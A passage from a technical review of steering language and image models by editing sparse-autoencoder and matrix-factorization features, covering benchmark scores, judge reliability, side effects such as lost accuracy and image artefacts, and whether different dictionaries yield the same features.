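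Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement on AxBench, but filtering features accounts for 71 per cent of the total gain at layer 20 and only 25 per cent at layer 31. They suggest that the rest, which appeared before any filtering, may come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge's ratings.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the AxBench figures for ReFT-r1 and the others cover all the concepts. If the concepts that passed are easier, every method would do better on them. The higher average doesn't help a user who needs a concept whose feature failed the filter. Even so, the filter takes only about one run of the model per feature, and it removes features that have little effect. The best filtered results were still only about half as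 good as prompting.

### Relabelling the features

To label features, Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They compared the predictions with the real tags using an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag was. After discarding tags with too few posts and features with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

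On Gemma 2 9B, the relabelled features scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA result for several forums at both layers tested, though prompting scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure only on the later layer, so the result at the earlier layer is the stronger evidence.

Using Stack Exchange tags changed the concepts as well as the labels. The tags are simpler than most automatic feature descriptions, and prompting also improved when it used them, possibly because the model understood them better. The LoRA figure came from AxBench, which used its original concepts and different layers. LoRA might also have improved on the simpler concepts, so the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good at the same task.

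Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for every concept in AxBench, so the earlier discussion of edit strengths was wrong to follow Jørgensen and Hansen in treating their separate strength for each feature as a second change from AxBench. The two studies differ in how much data they used to choose each strength. Jørgensen and Hansen repeatedly split their 20 answers at each strength, choosing the strength on one part and scoring it on the other. Wu and colleagues had only five answers for choosing each strength, so they probably picked a poor one more often.

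The procedure also selected better features. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the selected features' original labels, those features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output-score filter. That filter had only a modest effect throughout, whereas Arad and colleagues found that it gave a large gain at layer 20.

On the concept score alone, the relabelled features came close to prompting, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They checked one other model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and couldn't steer it well with the public dictionary they used.

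### Steering with matrix factorization

Shafran and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B using semi-NMF features, sparse autoencoders and differences of averages, and compared the results. Each method changed the model's continuation of "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then rated the text on AxBench's concept and fluency scales. They omitted AxBench's instruct score because these base models had not been trained to follow instructions.

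The semi-NMF dictionary had 100 features. As in the detection test, the baselines included large public autoencoders and small ones trained on the same 200 sentences. This test used 100 random features from the large autoencoders. The difference of averages was computed from 72 generated sentences with each concept and 72 without it.

Semi-NMF beat the autoencoders at every layer and often matched or beat the difference of averages. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the averages pick up unrelated content from the example sentences, especially in early layers, where a token's activation contains little information about its context.

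Absolute scores were modest. In Llama, semi-NMF's combined concept and fluency score, which has a maximum of 2, was 0.10 at the first layer, rose to 0.45 at layer 23 and fell to 0.31 at the last. At early layers, the text often contained the concept but was no longer fluent.

These figures also use the best of 14 settings of strength and sign for each feature, chosen and scored on the same texts. If all 14 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best score would still be about 1.7 standard deviations above the true value. Every method had the same advantage, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. AxBench tested each chosen strength on new instructions, so it gives a more realistic idea of what a user would get.

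Each unsupervised method was also scored on the concepts it had found. A public autoencoder with thousands of features contains many obscure ones, while the semi-NMF features came from sentences about 20 chosen concepts. Training the difference of averages on concepts from both sources partly controls for this difference. At later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that each direction most promotes or suppresses, so the steered text was compared with a description of steering's likely effect. That is easier to match than a concept someone had named beforehand.

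### Do interpretable features steer better?

A user browsing a dictionary of features will naturally pick one with a clear meaning. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) studied whether this is a good strategy. It measured interpretability with a test from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. In this test, a judge model describes a feature from examples and then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

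Jørgensen and Hansen summarize the finding as some correlation between interpretability and steering performance, strongest for JumpReLU autoencoders with few active features. In their own experiments on Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries with few active features steered the model about as well as those with more.

In the study of CLIP features described earlier, Kulkarni and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the features whose labels fitted better than average also steered better than average, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. When they repeated the analysis with a different image encoder, DINOv2, the figures were 46 and 42 per cent. A feature whose label fits well is therefore only slightly more likely to steer well.

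Even this small difference may be partly an artefact. The steering score measures how closely the model's answer matches the label, so a bad label can lower both scores. A feature that reliably produces pictures of lakes would score badly on steering if its label were "office".

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained new features to recognise chosen concepts. These had better-fitting labels than the original features they kept (0.323 against 0.238), but steered slightly worse (0.231 against 0.263). The original features had an advantage in steering because they had been kept partly for their steering scores, but training a feature to recognise a concept still did not make it the best one for producing that concept.

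A feature's direction may be a better guide than its statistical ranking to how well it steers the model. Liu and colleagues found that features pointing in much the same direction as a trained classifier's concept vector tended to steer about equally well, even when their statistical rankings differed.

### Testing that nothing else changed

AxBench penalizes an edit that ruins the answer, but not one that adds a second, unwanted concept to a fluent and relevant answer. *Isolation* tests check for such side effects. A simple example is the scoring of ESSI, which measured both how often the target object disappeared and how often the other objects remained recognisable.

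RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, tests whether an edit changes one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, an editor finds the features that seem to represent the country in the prompt "Paris is in the country of" and gives them the values they have for Tokyo. The model should now continue the prompt with "Japan", but it should still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL averages the success rates on the two kinds of prompt. An edit that does nothing therefore scores 50 per cent, because it never changes the country and always preserves the language.

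Testing an edit requires deciding in advance which facts should stay the same. If a model infers the language from the country, an edit that directly changes only the country will also change the language. The benchmark will count this as a failure because it wrongly assumes that the model stores the two facts separately.

SAEBench includes two tests of concept removal. One trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, then zeroes the features most tied to one class. Accuracy should fall for that class and stay the same for the others. The other test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender always go together. Removing the gender features should make the classifier better at recognising professions in biographies where the two don't always go together. Both tests apply an added classifier to the edited activations, so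 a good result doesn't prove that the language model's own text would change in the same way.

For images, *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the edited region and the rest of the picture separately. Its benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. In a typical case, the goal is a red dress, but the picture's prompt gives no colour or a different one. A segmentation model outlines the dress, and the edit adds one feature's direction inside the outline at every step of generation. One score measures how much better the outlined region matches the words "red dress" after the edit, according to SigLIP 2, a model that compares images with text. The other measures how much the rest of the picture visibly changed.

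For each feature, D-Scope averages SigLIP 2's representations of the image patches that activate it most strongly. It then looks for the feature whose average best matches the user's words. Matching "red dress" directly often finds a feature for dresses rather than for red, so the *contrastive* version first subtracts the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mainly the colour.

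Xu and colleagues tested three image generators with 15 dictionaries each. For comparison, they also edited with the full difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt describing the desired picture. All the scores are multiplied by 1,000, and the gains for single features are averages over the dictionaries:

| Generator | Gain, direct search | Gain, contrastive search | Gain, full difference | Change outside, contrastive search | Change outside, full difference |
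|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 | 153–176 | 147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 47–56 | 60 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 230–255 | 219 |

A single feature achieved 69 to 82 per cent of the gain from the full difference, without a second picture. In the two SANA models, however, it also changed more of the surroundings with all 15 dictionaries, so a sparse edit is not always local. The outline limits where the edit enters the network, but later layers can spread its effects. Xu and colleagues suggest that their search finds features by what activates them, while the effect on the surroundings depends on what the decoder direction adds.

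The way they chose the strength made this worse. For each case, they reported the strength with the largest gain inside the outline, regardless of the change outside it. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside without increasing the gain inside. A fairer comparison would set the same limit on change outside the outline for every method, then measure each method's gain inside it.

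Choosing the edit strength by the same score used to report the results also inflates the gains. Random variation alone would make the best of several strengths look somewhat better than no edit, and the main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen feature to measure this effect. SigLIP 2 both finds the feature and scores the result, so a quirk of that model could affect both steps in the same way. A second scoring model or human ratings would help rule this out.

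Xu and colleagues also found that a dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have few features to edit with. One dictionary for Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97 per cent of the variance, but only 1.5 per cent of its features were in use.

### How far to trust the judge

Most of the language-model results above depend on a judge model's ratings. Shafran and colleagues compared ratings from their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with people's ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. With so few examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88.

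The sample was balanced, which probably means that high and low ratings were about equally common. But in the experiments, most scores were low. Telling a clear success from a clear failure is easier than ranking many low-scoring outputs, so agreement on typical outputs may be below 0.8.

A judge's scores can also correlate perfectly with people's scores even if the judge is stricter and gives every text exactly one point less. This matters in AxBench because it combines scores with a harmonic mean, so lowering one score from 1 to 0 reduces the whole result to zero.

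Jørgensen and Hansen found answers where this may have happened. With an "ornithology" feature amplified, Gemma 2 9B described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches. The judge gave 1 for fluency, 1 for the instruction and 0 for the concept, so the answer's overall score was 0. A concept score of 1 would have raised the overall score to 1, and a concept score of 2 would have raised it to 1.2. In another case, the feature's label was "training", and the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge again gave 0 for the concept, partly because of the label, since the word "training" alone doesn't show that the tag came from a sports forum.

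In a small trial, Danish students rated somewhat more generously than GPT-4o-mini on some scales. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but they note that the trial was too small to be conclusive. A uniformly strict judge would lower every method's score but might not change the ranking. A judge that misses indirect references to a concept would lower the scores for steering more than those for prompting, because a prompted model tends to mention the concept by name.

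Scores from different papers are the hardest to compare. Arad and colleagues followed AxBench's procedure with the same model, layer and kind of feature, but at layer 31 their unfiltered score was 2.8 times the published one. That difference is larger than most improvements reported for new steering methods. A claim that one method beats another is therefore much stronger if the same researchers tested both with the same concepts, instructions and judge.

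## Unintended changes and dependence on context

An edit can achieve its goal and still damage other parts of the output. The damage is often visible in images, where removing an object may leave a grey blob or turn almost the whole picture grey. It is harder to notice in language models, because the text may stay fluent while the model gets worse at arithmetic.

### Activations the network never produces

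An *off-distribution activation* is an edited activation unlike any the network produces by itself. The later layers were trained only on ordinary activations, so they may respond badly to others. Large negative edits are a likely cause of off-distribution activations. SAeUron and SAEmnesia remove objects from Stable Diffusion's images with the same formula as ESSI, at strengths between −1 and −30. At a strength of −20, a code entry of 4 becomes −40 if the feature's average is 0.5, but the encoder never produces negative entries.

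Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how far such edits push activations. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia and the guided autoencoder of Härle and colleagues on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the dictionary of Surkov and colleagues on SDXL Turbo. For each of 20 objects, they generated an image with and without the edit and compared the activations of the patches where the features had detected the object. The table shows how many of the individual numbers in the edited activations, and how many of the activations' lengths, fell outside the original range at each method's median strength. The last column shows how many edited images had visible artefacts:

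| Method | Numbers out of range | Lengths out of range | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| Guided autoencoder | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo dictionary | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure for SDXL Turbo as about half. Most original activations had lengths of around 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000. SAeUron and SAEmnesia also leave out the reconstruction error, so part of their shift may come from the reconstruction rather than the edited features.

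The judge model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct counted the artefacts, with instructions to flag images that contained a large blob that clashed with the surrounding style, were mostly one colour, or showed a faint silhouette on a flat background. It flagged only 2 per cent of unedited images from Stable Diffusion and 1 per cent from SDXL Turbo.

The success rates that earlier papers reported for these methods don't reflect this damage. Those papers counted an object as removed if an image classifier no longer recognised it, so even a uniformly grey picture would count as a success.

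### Replacing patches instead of editing features

The same features can still be good at locating an object. Cassano and colleagues used them only for that purpose, in a method they call patch embedding replacement:

1. Mark every patch in which at least one of the object's features is stronger than its average.
2. Mark the neighbouring patches too, since information about the object spreads into them.
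3. Replace the activation of each marked patch with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image, at the same step of generation.

The method never uses the decoder and has no strength to tune. Every replacement is an activation that the network has just produced, although it now sits in an unusual place. Artefacts became much rarer with all four dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Artefacts after replacement | Object removed by editing | Object removed by replacement |
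|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| Guided autoencoder | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo dictionary | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

The 8 per cent for SDXL Turbo is less impressive than it looks, because the object was still recognisable in about 86 per cent of the images. For the other three, replacement removed objects about as well as editing, or better. Step 2 was essential for SAeUron, because replacing only the patches the features had marked removed the object in just 49 per cent of cases. Copying from the nearest unmarked patch instead of a random one also removed fewer objects, perhaps because nearby patches still contain traces of the object.

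The improvement varied by object. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98.0 to 3.9 per cent for birds and from 74.5 to 5.9 per cent for bears. For dogs it fell only from 56.9 to 52.9 per cent, and for humans it stayed at 31.4 per cent. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the features detect each object.

Two studies with people support the main result. In the first, 18 people looked for artefacts in a sample of 150 images:

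| | Unedited | SAEmnesia | SAEmnesia's features with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Judge model | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

The judge model missed more than half of the faulty SAEmnesia images and flagged some unedited ones that people considered fine. Its artefact rates for editing are therefore probably too low, and the real advantage of replacement is probably larger than it measured.

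In the second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images and gave 1,183 judgements. They preferred replacement in 885 and SAEmnesia in 42. The other 256 were ties, including 231 (about a fifth of all judgements) in which they rated both images as bad.

Replacement lacks most of the advantages of feature reweighting. It can't strengthen a concept or reduce it by half, and it discards everything in a marked patch. If a leash crosses a dog's chest, removing the leash this way would also remove part of the dog.

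### Lost abilities in language models

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained a TopK dictionary of 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find candidates, they recorded which features were active while the model refused to write instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers then fixed candidates at 12 and measured refusals on 250 test questions. For the main experiments, they chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect, set it to 10 or 12, and kept the reconstruction error.

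The table compares these edits with a written instruction to consider safety before answering. The first two columns use prompts from the Wild Guard benchmark. The others show accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
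| Written instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature set to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature set to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

As intended, the edit blocked unsafe prompts much more effectively than the instruction did. It also caused some extra refusals of safe prompts, which is unsurprising. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question. Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the edited model chose answer C far more often than any other.

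They next amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is therefore not specific to refusal. It also occurred outside Phi-3 Mini. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, amplifying a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

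O'Brien and colleagues don't know the cause. One possibility is off-distribution activations, since a constant value of 12 on every token is unusual for a sparse feature. They also used a fairly small dictionary, and a larger one might contain narrower features with fewer side effects.

### Effects that a feature's examples don't predict

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a similar study of Claude 3 Sonnet, with more attention to where side effects appear. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, based on the texts that activated them. They added each feature's direction, scaled by factors from −20 to 20, and tested all 29 features on every benchmark.

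For all 29 features, general knowledge held up fairly well at factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. Many edits within the range had the expected effect. For example, raising the factor for an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50 percentage points.

Other effects were unexpected. The same anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, although it isn't particularly active in texts about age. Someone choosing features by their labels would have picked the less effective one for immigration and might not have checked for age bias.

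These side effects may partly reflect associations in the model. If opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often appear together in the training data, any method that makes the model express one may also make the other more likely. In Anthropic's limited tests, rewording the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which fits this explanation. The experiment also applied steering to both the question and the answer, so some answers may have changed because the model read the question differently.

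Two of the features had broad, useful effects. Raising one for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. A neutrality feature also lowered bias in all nine categories, with a slight loss of accuracy.

### The same feature in many contexts

An edit's side effects would be easier to manage if they were always the same. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether they are in Gemma 2 2B, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They expected the consistency of the side effects to depend on what the edited feature does.

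A *value-like* feature represents fixed information. A feature for Paris stands for the same city in a question about France's capital and in a comparison of places to visit, so removing it might have similar effects in both. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. It has to help raise the logit of "apple" when the earlier word is "apple" and the logit of "car" when it is "car".

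The analysis has five steps:

1. Encode and decode the activation at layer 12, run the rest of the model on the reconstruction and record the logits.
2. Do the same with the feature's code entry set to zero.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. The result is a vector with one number for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Repeat this for up to 64 prompts in which the feature is active, and scale each vector to length one.
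5. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors and take the average.

Both runs use the reconstruction, so the difference between them comes from the feature alone. Step 2 always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so if the resulting logit changes point in different directions, the later layers must have responded differently.

With a vocabulary of just "apple" and "car", removing a copying feature might change the logits by (−2, 0) in one prompt and by (0, −2) in another. The cosine similarity of these two changes is 0, so the effects have no common direction. If removing another feature changed the logits by (−2, 0) and (−3, 0), the similarity would be 1, because only the size of the effect differs.

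An average close to 1 means the feature has one consistent effect on the output. If the average is low, the effects may still follow a looser pattern, such as opposite effects along a single line, a few distinct directions, or variation within a small number of dimensions. The remaining features' effects are spread over many dimensions or fit none of these patterns.

To find pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, including copying from random word sequences and applying rules about invented categories. One of the four, translating single words, also draws on stored knowledge. They kept features that were active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. In a task that required matching words to labels, removing nine of these features from the TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, whereas removing nine similarly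 active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. To find value-like features, they used the RAVEL task of changing a city's country and kept the features that an automatic search selected for making that change.

The table shows the results for three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable prompts, which were 45 per cent of those selected:

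| Features | Number analysed | One direction | A few dimensions | Other pattern | Diffuse or no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all dictionaries | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 718 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 1,211 |

Only 1.3 per cent of pointer-like features and 0.2 per cent of value-like features had a single consistent effect, so value-like features weren't more consistent on this strictest measure. However, the effects of value-like features stayed within a few dimensions more often, 14 to 36 per cent of the time depending on the dictionary, compared with about 1 per cent for pointer-like features.

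The way Hoang and colleagues selected features probably contributed to these results. A feature that is active on nearly every copying prompt, whatever the word, can hardly favour one particular word, so the selection rule makes a consistent effect unlikely. The search for value-like features was too broad. It selected 12,900 features from the ReLU dictionary, a fifth of the total, and surely not all of them represent countries. Scaling every effect to length one also gives a tiny, erratic effect as much influence as a large one.

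An edit can also be reliable without passing this test, because the comparison covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 2, but also shifts the other logits by a vector of length 4 that is perpendicular to the shift for every other prompt. The similarity between the effects on any two prompts is then 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, even though the effect on "France" is always the same. The analysis therefore shows that an edit's full effect is rarely the same across prompts, but not that its intended effect is unreliable. It covers one layer of one model, and it tests removing features, not amplifying them.

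### Smaller strengths

The simplest response to side effects is to edit less. Anthropic's safe range suggests this can work, as do the two settings that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Lowering the setting from 12 to 10 recovered about two thirds of the lost MMLU accuracy and reduced the refusal rate for unsafe prompts by only 5 points.

But small edits often don't do enough. In Phi-3 Mini, the text mostly began to change only at values above 10, but at 10 the model had already lost 10 points on MMLU. In Cassano and colleagues' example of removing horses, weak edits left the horse partly in place and strong ones ruined the picture. There may be no strength in between that avoids both problems.

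Another option is to edit only when necessary. A model doesn't need a stronger refusal feature while solving a mathematics problem, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a separate classifier to switch the edit on for suspicious prompts. This protects performance on ordinary prompts, but the side effects remain whenever the edit is on.

### Choosing features with fewer side effects

Arad and colleagues designed their output score to find features that clearly affect the output. Even a low threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60 per cent of the features they sampled from Gemma 2, so a randomly chosen feature is usually a poor candidate for steering. However, the score comes from a single neutral prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the feature would have the same effect in other contexts, or what else would change. The supervised labels in *Steering LLMs?* also improved steering, but AxBench,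 which both studies used, doesn't measure whether the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict side effects directly, before any steering. He measured two properties of 300 features in each of four language models by adding each feature's direction to the last token of many texts:

- *Stability* is the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the change in the logits for one text and the average change over all texts. It is 1 if the effect always lies along the same line.
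- *Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

A linear model then learned to predict these properties from statistics that don't require steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours and how strongly it acts on the output. Duan used the predictions to pick features that should be clean and features that should be messy from a set the linear model hadn't seen, and steered with both groups on new texts:

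| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions significantly improved both stability and collateral in GPT-2 Small, only stability in Pythia, and only collateral in Gemma and Llama. Collateral fell by 26 per cent in Llama but just 4 per cent in Gemma. The most informative statistic also varied between models. In GPT-2 Small it was crowding by neighbouring features, while in Llama the best predictor of collateral was the strength of the feature's direct effect on the output. A user would therefore have to measure some features in each new model before the predictions could be useful.

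Stability was low in both larger models, even for the features that Duan expected to be clean. This agrees with the results of Hoang and colleagues for Gemma 2 2B and for features not selected for a particular task. Choosing better features reduced side effects in these models but didn't make the effects consistent. Duan's groups had only 25 to 32 features each, and he tested most models at a single strength.

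### Edits that improve a classifier

Some edits make a network better at its task. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found features in CLIP's image encoder that were more active on images with a misleading clue than on images without it, and set them to zero. The misleading clue was blond hair when the classifier had to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and the background when it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

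They judged the edit mainly by accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of class and clue on which the classifier makes the most mistakes:

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | All images, before | All images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 77.8% | 81.1% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 68.8% | 72.0% |

The gains are small, even with the best layer and dictionary. The published worst-group percentages for the first task are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that this group had 180 images and that the edit corrected about six more of them. Still, accuracy on this group improved at all twelve layers, and removing neurons instead of features gave at most 78.9 per cent. Under a looser rule that let accuracy on other groups fall by up to 4 per cent, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7 per cent for the faces and 36.6 per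 cent for the birds.

The clearest benefit was on images with misleading writing on them. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because the word "tiger" is written on it. Joseph and colleagues zeroed 495 of 49,152 features in the last layer, chosen because they responded to written text or pointed in a similar direction to features that did. Accuracy on three sets of such images rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 per cent and from 54 to 79 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

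Three things probably made these edits safer than the ones that damaged Stable Diffusion and Phi-3 Mini. Zero, unlike −40, is a normal value for a code entry, since most entries are usually zero. The network also didn't need the removed content for its task. Finally, a classifier only has to rank the right answer first, so it can tolerate small changes that might be visible in a picture.

Amplifying features can help as well. In Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, the edit raises all the active features of an image in CLIP by the same factor:

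x′ = x + α(x̂ − b)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is the dictionary's constant term, which is close to the average activation, and α sets the strength. The edit then restores the original length of x. It improved accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points on three sets of images, using dictionaries trained on unlabelled images of the same kind. When the researchers replaced the original activation with a reconstruction, accuracy on one set fell from 57 per cent to between 31 and 39 per cent, depending on the variant. They therefore recommend leaving an image unedited if its reconstruction error is high.

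This is weak evidence for reweighting individual features. If the reconstruction were perfect, the formula would become x + α(x − b), which exaggerates how the image differs from the average and doesn't need a dictionary. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried a selective version that raises features typical of similar images in the same class and lowers those typical of other classes. Given the true labels of the similar images, this version raised accuracy on one set from 64 to 85 per cent. But a baseline that steers CLIP with the same kind of labels reached 84 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from the labels.

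## Whether another dictionary would give the same edit

Most experiments described so far used a single dictionary for each layer. Another dictionary for the same activations may contain different features, so deleting its "grass" feature may have a different effect.

### Two exact factorizations of the same data

Suppose neuron 1 responds to dogs and neuron 2 to grass, and two photographs have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). NMF can rebuild both without any error in at least two ways. The last two columns show what remains of each photograph after someone deletes the grassier feature of each dictionary, which is the one listed last:

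| Dictionary | Features | Code of (2, 1) | Code of (1, 2) | (2, 1) after the edit | (1, 2) after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mixed | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The edit removes the grass from both photographs with the separate dictionary, but with the mixed one it leaves one photograph unchanged and erases the other. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so that measure can't be used to choose between them. Choosing the sparser code would favour the mixed dictionary, which needs only one feature per photograph.

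A factorization is *unique* if the only alternatives reorder the features or rescale them, with matching changes to the codes. An exact NMF is unique if it meets two conditions:

- For every feature, some activation contains that feature and no other.
- For every feature, some neuron belongs to that feature and no other.

Restricting the data to these activations and neurons gives a small table with nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Two non-negative tables of that size can multiply to such a table only if each has a single nonzero entry in every row, so only the order and scale of the features can vary. Neither condition alone guarantees a unique dictionary. The separate dictionary meets only the condition on neurons, because both photographs contain both features, and the mixed dictionary meets only the condition on activations, because both of its features use both neurons. Adding photographs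 of a dog without grass, (1, 0), and an empty lawn, (0, 1), would make the separate dictionary the only exact solution with two features.

Weaker conditions can also guarantee uniqueness, but it always fails if one feature occurs only where another does. Suppose every photograph with a dog also contains grass. Let w₁ and w₂ be the dog and grass features and u₁ and u₂ their code entries. Then for any small positive ε,

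u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ = u₁(w₁ + εw₂) + (u₂ − εu₁)w₂

The new grass entry, u₂ − εu₁, stays non-negative because grass is present wherever the dog is, so the dog feature can contain some grass without losing accuracy. The decomposition is likewise not unique if every neuron in one feature also belongs to another. With real activations, NMF only finds an approximation and may reach different solutions from different starting guesses.

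Semi-NMF is never unique with two or more features. Because its features may contain negative numbers, we can subtract εw₂ from feature w₁ and add εu₁ to code u₂ for any ε > 0, and the reconstruction stays the same while the codes stay non-negative. The method of Shafran and colleagues therefore relies on its rule of keeping only the largest 1 per cent of each feature's entries to narrow the choice of features.

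### Different random seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

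Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Even a feature that appears in both dictionaries may give a different edit, because its direction can differ between them. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, adding a unit vector along one moves the activation 0.7 units along the other and 0.71 units perpendicular to it.

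Overlap fell as dictionaries grew or had more features active at a time, and rose with longer training. It was higher among ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty than among TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Overlap among those dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that one trained from a different seed would contain the same features.

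The features without a counterpart were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the other dictionary would not have found a feature for those citations.

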